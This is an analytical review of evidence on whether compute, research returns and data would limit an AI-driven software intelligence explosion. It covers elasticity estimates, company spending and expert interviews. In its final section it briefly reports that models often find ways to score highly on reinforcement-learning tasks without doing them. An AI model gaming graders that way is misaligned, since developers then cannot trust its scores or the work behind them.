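Davidson argues instead from the ceilings themselves. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up algorithmic progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than 30-fold, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He formed this view by talking to AI researchers and thinking through what abundant labour could do, so it is a judgement about σ rather than a measurement. Forethought's interviewees guessed that AI progress overall would speed up 2- to 20-fold. If algorithms account for half of that progress, this implies that algorithms would improve 3 to 39 times faster, a range wide enough to include the thousandfold figure for every model in the table.

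Ryan Greenblatt gave a stronger reason to doubt a low σ in the discussion of Davidson's essay. He estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the number of people working on frontier AI had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. The formula treats labour and compute symmetrically, so with a low σ, this uneven growth should have left labour so scarce that extra chips were nearly worthless, but companies kept buying them.

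Another reader objected that compute had also become far cheaper relative to wages, so companies would have shifted towards it at almost any σ. Davidson still found Greenblatt's argument compelling against the simple version of the formula, and it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. He thought the argument was weaker if the second input is the number of large tests, which has not grown nearly as much.

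Greenblatt also imagined a company with OpenAI's resources but staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly, the best of them only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He guessed that it would progress perhaps ten times more slowly. If so, it would be an odd coincidence for the gains from better researchers to run out at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff. Davidson considered this probably the strongest argument against a low ceiling on those gains, even when large tests are the scarce input, but not a decisive one. A defender of the ceiling can reply that today's researchers already complain about a lack of compute, whereas the aliens would have more than they could use.

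### The probability Davidson ends with

Davidson concludes that a shortage of compute probably wouldn't stop a software intelligence explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. He considers the models with ρ between −0.2 and 0 similar until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This understates the difference, because the pace of progress they predict already differs threefold when labour has grown a thousandfold. At 100,000-fold, the pace is 316 times today's if ρ is 0 and 20 times if it is −0.2.

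He tentatively puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defines an explosion as effective compute rising at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. He isn't sure that he and Epoch AI disagree about the outcome.

His definition is harder to meet the more slowly algorithms improve today. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a 100,000-fold gain within a year requires progress to average five times the current pace, which is just below the ceiling for a ρ of −0.4. If efficiency grows only threefold a year, the same gain requires an average of more than ten times the current pace. A ρ of −0.4 then rules out the explosion, while a ρ of −0.2 permits it once labour has grown about a thousandfold, provided ideas do not become much harder to find along the way.

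## Weighing the evidence on whether researchers or experiments are scarcer

The values of σ discussed so far came from factories or from judgement. Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate from the records of AI companies. They studied how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek combined staff with experiment compute between 2014 and 2024, while computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs replace each other easily. Their first equation is:

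ln(E/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

E is experiment compute, L is the number of staff, w is the average wage and p is the price of a unit of computing power.

Much of the data is guesswork. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include people who do no research. Wages come from company accounts for DeepMind in 2014–2023 and OpenAI in 2016–2018. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the cost of renting the chips each company probably had that year. They had no record of experiment compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They report 27 company-years of data, but the periods they list add up to 25.

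The first equation gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Allowing for noise in the data raises the standard error to 0.66. At that value of σ, a laboratory could keep speeding up without limit by adding labour alone.

Their second version assumes that what researchers need is experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Each of these becomes more expensive as frontier models grow, so the equation gains a term for training compute, T:

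ln(E/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln(T)

The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with noisy data. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions, so extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

### How one history gives two answers

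Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while a company's staff and wages stay the same, and the company responds by using 100 times as much experiment compute. The relative price has changed tenfold and the ratio of compute to staff 100-fold, so the first equation gives a σ of 2.

Suppose the company's largest training run has also grown 100-fold. An experiment at 1% of that size now needs 100 times as much compute, and each unit of compute costs a tenth as much, so the experiment costs ten times as much as before. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per employee despite the tenfold rise in cost, so σ is 0.

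Both calculations are correct, but their equations assume in advance different answers to whether an experiment of a given size becomes less useful as the largest models grow. Whitfill and Wu see one sign that the first version is wrong, because adding training compute changed σ, which should not happen if the original equation is correct. When they first circulated the work, they said they would choose the second version if they had to, but acknowledged that an extra term can make the error worse if both versions are wrong.

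### How far to trust the estimates

Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation with different data and report qualitatively similar results each time. Their description is accurate for the second version but less so for the first. The standard errors in brackets below allow for noisy data.

| Data | Company-years | σ, any experiment compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
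| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute priced differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

Pricing compute differently lowers the estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89, and the pace of progress has a ceiling only if σ is below 1. With equal weights, that ceiling would be about 300 times today's pace, so it would hardly matter in practice. The estimate of σ for 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1.

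The fixed ratio of one third weakens the second version the most. If experiment compute is assumed to be always a third of training compute, the calculated number of near-frontier experiments a company can run stays constant, even if the real number changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason. The second equation fits the data almost perfectly, but this is little evidence that it is right, because the fixed ratio puts training compute on both sides of the equation.

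One critic calculated that Whitfill and Wu's method puts OpenAI's experiment compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, but OpenAI reportedly spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. Whitfill and Wu replied that an undercount does not bias the first estimate if it is unrelated to the relative price of labour and compute. That condition is hard to guarantee because so much in the industry changed at the same time.

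Another critic doubted that companies buy the cheapest effective mix of inputs, which the method assumes. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold and doubling its chips 1.18-fold, although it spends more on chips. By his figures, Anthropic was spending nine times as much on chips, relative to their value, as on researchers. Whitfill and Wu had better data for OpenAI, which reduced the gap to less than a factor of four, but they agreed that the cost of hiring very quickly could distort the results.

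Rental prices also overstate the cost of experiments, because each unit of compute did more as algorithms improved. Correcting for this moves the main estimate of 2.58 towards 1, though not below it, and leaves the second version unchanged. Finally, the data do not distinguish between employees. Companies could not hire people who think 50 times as fast, so their records contain no evidence about what such researchers could do with the same chips.

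### What OpenAI spent its compute on

The ratio of one third also looks odd beside other estimates of OpenAI's spending. According to press reports, OpenAI's compute in 2024 cost $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, the last being one year's share of a bill spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which makes the full research bill $2 billion. It then combined research and training into $5 billion for research and development, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two.

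Epoch AI separately estimated what the final training runs cost. The most expensive was GPT-4.5's, which probably used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Even at the top of all three ranges, that run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. Epoch AI's central estimate for all the released models is about $500 million, or 10% of the total.

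That leaves nine dollars of other research compute for every dollar of final training, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed 33 cents. Some of the 90% paid for things other than experiments, such as generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released. Two Chinese companies show a similar pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the companies' stock market filings and found that final runs took 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the money.

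The ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up progress falls as compute's share of research spending rises. OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries in 2024. Compared with $4.5 billion of compute, that is a labour share of 13%, and with a ρ of −0.2 unlimited labour could only double the pace of progress. If salaries are only 40% of total pay, as Whitfill and Wu assume, labour's share is 28% and the ceiling is about five times today's pace. Both shares are rough, because not all staff do research and not all compute is used for experiments. But Davidson's equal weights, which put the ceiling at 32 times today's pace, seem to overstate labour's share.

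These figures are also getting old. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise to about $9 billion in 2025, and OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026. The 2024 split may no longer hold because coding agents now use a growing share of research compute.

### What five researchers expected

People who run these experiments can report what slows them down. Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to estimate how much faster one of their own big projects would have gone with 900 times the labour. They then estimated how quickly several years of ordinary AI progress would happen with that much labour. The scenario included extra chips to run the AI workers supplying the labour, so they did not compete with experiments for compute.

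| Researcher | Own project | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times faster | 1.5 times over 3 years' worth, 2 to 2.5 over 10, 3 over 30 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 over 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 20 over 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 | 10 over 3 years' worth, 2.5 to 3.3 over 10 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 over 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 over 10 |

Most of them named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so more labour would not help enormously. Another listed many things AI workers could improve, including the model's design and the choice of training data, but said each change would still need testing.

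The researchers disagreed about how far better research could make up for scarce chips. Estimates of the gain from running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold, and estimates of the gain from allocating people and chips better ranged from 5% to 100-fold. Researcher 5 thought that fixing bugs, designing better experiments, using smaller ones and allocating resources well would each help by at most 20%. Those gains multiply to about 1.5-fold, yet the researcher expected progress to go 3 to 10 times faster overall. Either the rest would come from something else, such as faster coding, or the overall figure was a looser guess.

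The researchers also disagreed about how the speed-up would change over time. Researcher 4 expected it to shrink from tenfold to about threefold as the easy gains ran out, while researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow. One interviewee thought that a new paradigm as important as the Transformer would probably arrive within 3 to 10 years, and that abundant labour would bring it much sooner.

For periods of around ten years, the middle of the five estimates, which is one person's opinion, is that AI progress would be about 3.3 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of AI progress, they would improve 5.6 times as fast, close to the 4.9 that the formula gives for a thousandfold increase in labour when σ is 0.71. Researcher 3's estimate is closer to the formula's result when σ is 1.

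Forethought considers its interviewees most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress, so their emphasis on compute did not come from habitual sceptics. But the interviews took place in March 2024, before the first reasoning models and before AI agents wrote much research code. (One interviewee was also glad to hear that others expected a compute bottleneck, because the alternative sounded "terrifying".)

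### The slow corporation

Some forecasters try to sharpen such guesses by imagining a laboratory with worse researchers instead of better ones. A more detailed relative of Greenblatt's alien company compares three firms:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median at a frontier company | Typical mix at a frontier company | All as good as the world's best 100 |
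| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

Each firm has the same total compute, 10 million chip-years. AutomatedCorp's 50 years stand for one year in which AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people.

Most people intuitively expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. The inventor of the comparison guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so by the same reasoning AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. The inventor's best guess is 20 times. As with Greenblatt's aliens, anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why the second step would matter so much less than the first.

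The elasticity formula can supply that explanation. Leaving quality aside, SlowCorp has 250 times less labour than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times more. With equal weights at NormalCorp, the results are:

| | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp's progress compared with NormalCorp's | 16 times less | 33 times less | 57 times less |
| AutomatedCorp's progress compared with NormalCorp's | 50 times more | 12 times more | 5 times more |

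As σ falls, SlowCorp does worse and AutomatedCorp gains less. So a strong feeling that SlowCorp would be crippled suggests, if anything, that labour and compute are hard to swap, as believers in the ceiling think. It doesn't give us a reason to expect a large acceleration.

The inventor of the thought experiment would reply that the formula gets this result by placing NormalCorp at the balance point, where both inputs matter equally. SlowCorp's staff could assume the same about themselves and wrongly conclude that more labour would hardly help them. This is a good reply, but the objection to the alien argument applies here too: real researchers want more compute, while SlowCorp's, with 625,000 chips each, would not. The thought experiment therefore depends on the weights given to labour and compute, which are better estimated from company accounts than by intuition.

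Another objection is that SlowCorp looks hopeless partly because its methods were developed with far fewer chips per person. If AI research had always had SlowCorp's mix of inputs, researchers would have automated their searches for good settings and designed training runs to finish in a day, so the company would lose less. The same could apply in reverse to AutomatedCorp, whose researchers would have to find new ways of working with very few chips per person.

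### A decade of lopsided growth

Greenblatt bases his historical objection on his estimate that experiment compute grew at least 10,000 times more than labour in 13 years. If the two had equal weights at the start and σ was 0.71, the effect of 1% more compute on the pace of progress would have fallen from 0.5% to about 0.02%. Companies kept buying chips anyway, which is strong evidence against a low σ for raw computing power. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate uses largely the same evidence, with the fall in the price of compute added, so the two should not count as separate confirmations.

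Davidson replied by counting only near-frontier experiments, whose number he guessed had fallen a little over the decade. He estimated that the workforce had grown perhaps 100-fold, but that effective labour had grown only tenfold after allowing for less able recruits and duplicated work. At a σ of 0.71, that would have reduced the effect of 1% more labour from 0.5% to 0.28%. Labour would have become less useful but still made a difference, which is roughly how the field looks. A low σ can therefore be consistent with the historical record, but only if small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones.

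Greenblatt found that implausible because the size of the largest training run keeps changing, and he saw no reason for an experiment's value to depend on it. If old results lost their value whenever models grew, the past decade's algorithmic progress would be irrelevant to the most powerful future systems, yet companies still use Transformers. A laboratory short of compute could also stop enlarging its models and do all its research at a size that allows many experiments. To make up for forgoing a thousandfold increase in training compute, it would need three years of algorithmic progress at tenfold a year, or about six years at threefold. If research had become ten times faster, it could make that progress within months.

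Davidson answered that some methods may be impossible to discover at a small scale. A model like GPT-2 is probably too weak to learn to use tools or reason at length, so experiments on it would have shown nothing, however many people designed them. Sholto Douglas, who has worked on training frontier models, said in an interview that his colleagues have long lists of ideas and that some changes that help small models make large ones worse. He said the hard part is choosing which ideas to pursue with imperfect information. Better judgement and more large tests would both help with that choice.

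Both sides are probably right about some methods. A lab with abundant labour but few chips could find improvements that help equally at every scale, but it could easily miss those whose benefit grows with scale, as the Transformer's did in tests by Gundlach and colleagues.

### Experiments that could settle it

The direct test is to randomise how much labour and compute teams get, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Whitfill and Wu also planned randomised trials. Only large cuts in compute would distinguish between the rival values of σ, and even then the results could be misleading. Teams with few chips can borrow results from better-funded colleagues, which makes compute look less necessary than it is. A trial lasting only a few months would make compute look more necessary than it is, because it would end before the teams had adapted their methods.

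Another option is to try improvements found in small training runs in much larger ones. This would test the assumption on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ. The studies of small models by Gundlach and colleagues and by Patel and Han are a start, but only a handful of companies could afford to repeat the test at the frontier. It would be cheaper to check whether past discoveries came mainly from the laboratories with the most compute or from the same few people wherever they worked. The answer might be hard to interpret, because the richest laboratories also hire the most sought-after people.

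No company or academic group appears to have published a randomised trial of this kind. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) still call the evidence on compute mixed and say that more data are needed. They think the limited data suggest that AI could not set off an explosion through software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to training runs. Data from 27 company-years and a guessed ratio are thin support for that conclusion. Two of the co-authors, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, work for companies that hold much of the missing data. Chan, Winter and colleagues propose that governments consider making companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Economists could not work out σ from such reports alone, but they could replace the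 assumed one third with real figures.

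## Estimating whether a speed-up fades or feeds itself

The elasticity formula gives the pace of algorithmic progress for a given amount of labour and compute, but not how long that pace would last. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so the same effort brings slower progress later. But once AI systems do the research, each discovery can also make those systems better at research. Progress fades or accelerates depending on which effect is stronger.

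### The research law

Economists describe the first effect with a law that Chad Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth across a whole economy. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and colleagues used it in 2020 to measure the returns to research in particular technologies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more effort is applied at the same moment. Doubling effort doubles the pace if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate from the same effort halves each time efficiency doubles.

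The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. Efficiency grows at a steady rate only when rising effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, which happens when efficiency grows r times as fast as effort. If r is 1.5, each doubling of effort eventually brings one and a half doublings of efficiency.

Suppose that λ is 1 and β is two thirds, so r is 1.5, and that effort slightly more than doubles each year. Efficiency then triples each year. If effort jumps tenfold overnight and then grows at its old rate, progress is at first ten times as fast as before, but only four times as fast after three months and 1.8 times as fast after a year. Eventually progress returns to its old pace and the laboratory's lead stops growing. Its algorithms remain 10^1.5, or about 32, times as efficient as they would have been, which is a lead of about three years.

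### When AI supplies the labour

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the second effect with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only 3 papers and the third 4.5, the second lasts 1.5 months and the third a little over one month. Taken literally, that pattern leads to infinite progress eight months after the start. Progress neither slows nor speeds up if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before, because every doubling then takes the same time.

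This example leaves out experiments. To include them, let effort be a product of labour L and experiment compute E, which is the elasticity formula with σ equal to 1:

I = L^α × E^(1−α)

Here α (alpha) is labour's share of effort. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A, while experiment compute stays fixed. Effort then grows as A^α. Putting this into the research law gives:

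growth rate of A = constant × A^(αλ − β)

Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive, which requires αλ to exceed β. Dividing by β gives αr > 1. If labour's share is a third, r has to be above 3.

The condition is easier to meet if better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, both inputs grow with A, and so does total effort. Growth then accelerates if λ exceeds β, that is, if r is above 1.

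That gain disappears if the laboratory uses better algorithms to train more capable models and useful experiments have to get larger as the models improve. Research effort then grows only through labour, so αr again has to exceed 1 for the speed-up to feed itself.

With an r of 1.5, a λ of 1 and a labour share of one third, the three cases give:

| Experiments as algorithms improve | Must exceed 1 | Value | Time to double efficiency again |
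|---|---|---|---|
| Number stays fixed | αr | 0.5 | 26% longer each time |
| Become cheaper in step with algorithms | r | 1.5 | 21% shorter each time |
| Become cheaper, but have to grow with frontier models | αr | 0.5 | 26% longer each time |

So people who agree on r can still disagree about whether an explosion is possible if they accept different versions of Whitfill and Wu's model.

A speed-up that fades can still be large. If the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 26% longer than the last, efficiency improves about 70-fold in the first year, which equals nearly four years of progress at threefold a year. In a similar example from Forethought, with an r of 0.7 and no limit from experiments, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. With an r of 3, each doubling would instead take 63% as long as the last, so if the first took a month, later ones would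 soon take less than five days.

### What a low elasticity changes

Labour's share, α, stays constant only if σ is 1. If σ is below 1 and labour grows faster than experiments, extra labour matters less and less, so α falls. With a ρ of −0.4, a thousandfold increase in labour would cut α from a third to about 3%. Growth would then accelerate only if r were above 33, so an acceleration that began with αr above 1 would soon end.

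But if better algorithms increase the number of experiments as fast as the number of researchers, the ratio of labour to experiments doesn't change, so the condition is r > 1 whatever the value of σ. Epoch AI's case against an explosion therefore depends both on a low σ and on more efficient algorithms adding few useful experiments.

Labour may not grow exactly in proportion to A either. It does if A measures how efficiently trained models run, because doubling that efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many copies. But most estimates of algorithmic progress measure training efficiency instead. A laboratory can use the compute it saves in training to build a cleverer model, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers that model is worth. In the example with αr at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency would have to more than quadruple effective labour for growth to accelerate. That is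 possible if small gains in ability make AI much better at research, but past data on human researchers can't show whether they do.

### Estimates of r from other fields

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues reported about 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues got 0.25 from a more careful fit to the same data. If AI research resembled the economy as a whole, progress would fade even in the most favourable case.

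That comparison is weak evidence. Productivity and effort rose so closely together that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The data could not even rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity.

Software has higher returns. Erdil and colleagues found their best data in Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Using 255 measurements of its efficiency and a daily count of the tests its developers ran, they estimated an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is too imprecise to exclude an r of 1. Simply dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4, so estimates of r from that method alone could be badly wrong. The number of tests also measures experiments more than thinking, so the result is weak evidence of what extra labour would have achieved.

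For each of four other fields, they had only one average rate of improvement. They measured effort by counting the people who published on the subject. The last column of the table shows αr if labour's share is a third.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | r (90% interval) | αr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 0.48 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 0.53 |
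| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 2 years | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 1.18 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 0.36 |

All four central estimates of r are above 1, but only the one for SAT solvers stays above 1 when multiplied by a third, and it has some of the weakest data. The two-year doubling time for SAT algorithms comes from another study's remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. A single growth rate also can't determine a law with several unknowns, so Erdil and colleagues had to start with broad assumptions about which values were plausible. They warn that their results depend on those assumptions.

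Counting authors can also bias r in either direction. Vision researchers used ideas from other fields, and a broader count would probably have grown more slowly, which would raise r. But a count of authors leaves out the growth in their computing power, and including it would lower r. The figures for computer vision imply that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year. If experiment compute grew threefold a year and made up two thirds of effort, total effort grew about 2.6-fold a year, and r falls from 1.44 to roughly 1.

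### Adjusting for fixed chips

In Forethought's analysis, Eth and Davidson first adjust these estimates upwards. Training efficiency leaves out some improvements that multiply its effect, such as better fine-tuning and methods that let a model think faster. They think including these could raise r by up to a factor of two. They allow up to another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency measures miss, and arrive at an r of about 1 to 4.

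Such values would not be unusual for a fast-moving technology. Davidson had earlier estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending on AI chips halved the cost of computation about five times, though this estimate may be too high. But neither factor of two comes from a measurement, and the second is especially uncertain because it depends on deciding how much extra efficiency a new ability is worth.

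They then reduce the range to about 0.5 to 2, because the historical record comes from years when researchers had more chips each year. More chips let them run more experiments and train models of new sizes, each with its own easy discoveries. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have to keep looking for ideas at sizes they had already explored. However, Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If small experiments are generally that informative, a fixed stock of chips would matter less.

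Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made a more explicit correction. When they measured effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates of r were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They also made a separate estimate for language models using OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency had grown about threefold across the field. They gave compute a weight of two thirds, based on its share of research spending. In natural logarithms:

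r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

If experiment compute is fixed, only labour can grow, and it makes up a third of research effort, so αr is 0.32. Dividing the other estimates by three in the same way brings every central value below 1. Forethought's range of 1 to 4 becomes about 0.3 to 1.3, so an explosion is still possible but much less likely.

Dividing by three assumes that better algorithms don't increase the number of useful experiments. Someone who thinks small experiments remain useful would reject this correction and compare r itself with 1. The result also depends on how fast efficiency has grown. If it grew tenfold a year, which was Ho's later guess, r would be 2.0 and αr 0.67. Efficiency would have to grow more than 30-fold a year for αr to exceed 1. Only the highest estimates of catch-up progress are that large, and progress at the frontier is probably slower.

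Counting only OpenAI's inputs leaves out the academic research it drew on. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic labour and compute grew more slowly, so including them would raise r. They also doubt that the law holds when effort grows by orders of magnitude in a few years, since economists developed it for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year. The law's usual form implies that unlimited effort would bring unlimited progress at once, but even an infinite number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

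### Whether today's AI already meets the condition

So far the calculations have assumed that AI supplies all the labour. Cunningham and colleagues test a related condition for present-day AI, which mostly helps people do research. They multiply three quantities:

r × (growth in effort per unit of capability) × (growth in capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Efficiency grows threefold a year and research inputs grow roughly threefold, so they set r, the ratio of the two growth rates, at 1. They estimate from models' scores and training compute that multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points. Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research effort by about 15%.

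The estimate of the actual gain per point comes from comparing two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output from using AI. If the whole gain came over those 16 points, each point added about 9% to output, which is below the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The gain also applies only to labour, not to all research effort. If labour is a third of effort, quadrupling labour raises effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% a point. By that calculation, the feedback is about a fifth as strong as it must be for the speed-up to feed itself.

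Other assumptions make self-sustaining feedback more likely. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year rather than threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% a point, so a true gain of 9% would pass it. The average can also hide a recent increase in the gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect this gain to be growing, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their result is reasonable evidence that the feedback was not self-sustaining over the period as a whole, but weak evidence about the newest models.

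### How long an acceleration could last

Even if growth begins to accelerate, the exponents may not stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues describe a temporary spurt in which AI improves one part of training but not another. If each part uses half of the compute, reducing the first part's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. Code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

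A shortage of training compute could have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate findings by Gundlach and colleagues with an extreme model in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the amount of training compute. In that model, capability then stops rising until the laboratory trains on more chips, even if AI has already discovered far better methods. The true relation is probably less rigid, but if the gains from better algorithms depend on compute even partly in this way, past estimates of r are too optimistic for a laboratory with fixed hardware.

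Training also takes time, and the law omits this delay, as if each improvement helped the researchers at once. Forethought replies that a laboratory could use part of each gain to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, for example, a two-month run could take a third as long and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. Successive runs could then keep getting shorter. But less of each gain would go into capability, so an explosion would start later and proceed more slowly at first.

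Physical limits must eventually bring r down to zero, because no algorithm can extract unlimited ability from a fixed set of chips. Forethought sees no reason for that limit to lie just above the first AI able to automate research. The first such systems will probably use far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that much better learning methods are possible. This is a good reason to think the limit is high, but it is little help in estimating how hard it will be to find the ideas along the way.

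## Checking whether data sets the pace

The research law has terms for labour and experiment compute but none for data. This omission doesn't matter if a laboratory can use labour and compute to produce whatever data it needs. But some data may have to come from outside or may take a long time to arrive, which could slow a laboratory down even if it has plenty of researchers and chips.

Four kinds of data could run short:

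| Data | Who or what produces it | What limits its growth |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | Everyone who writes online | The number of people writing and how much they write |
| Expert demonstrations and grading | Paid specialists | Hiring, and checking the specialists' work |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks with checkable answers | Engineers and specialists | Quality control |
| Feedback from real use | Customers, markets and finished projects | Adoption, permission and elapsed time |

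### Human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated) estimated that web pages indexed by search engines held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024. (A token is about 0.8 of an English word.) The paper assumed that only 10–40% of this text was good enough to train on, but that training on the same text several times could be useful, which left a usable stock of about 400 trillion tokens. It expected the stock to grow by at most 10% a year while training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, so the largest models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028.

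Faster writing would hardly help. If the stock of text grew by 20% a year instead of 10%, after ten years it would be about 2.5 times as large as it would otherwise have been, and demand grows by roughly that factor in one year.

Epoch AI gives a higher estimate for the growth of language training sets, 3.7-fold a year. Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, and at that rate the largest sets would reach 400 trillion early in 2027. But not every developer has kept adding text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and 15 months later the Chinese company Moonshot trained a stronger model, Kimi K2, on about 16 trillion. If human text ran out, developers would lose one way of improving models, but they already rely heavily on others.

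### Experts and checkable tasks

One alternative is to pay experts to demonstrate their work. According to press reports cited in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* claims that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples, set grading criteria and explain their reasoning.

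Companies also buy tasks for reinforcement learning. Each task combines an instruction with an automatic grader, and the model attempts it inside an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use these tasks, and several put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reported that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, enough to buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each.

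Money can therefore increase supply quickly, but improving quality is harder. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Models often find ways to get a high score without doing the task, so builders have to revise their graders many times. A model also learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves, so people have to write harder tasks as models improve. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

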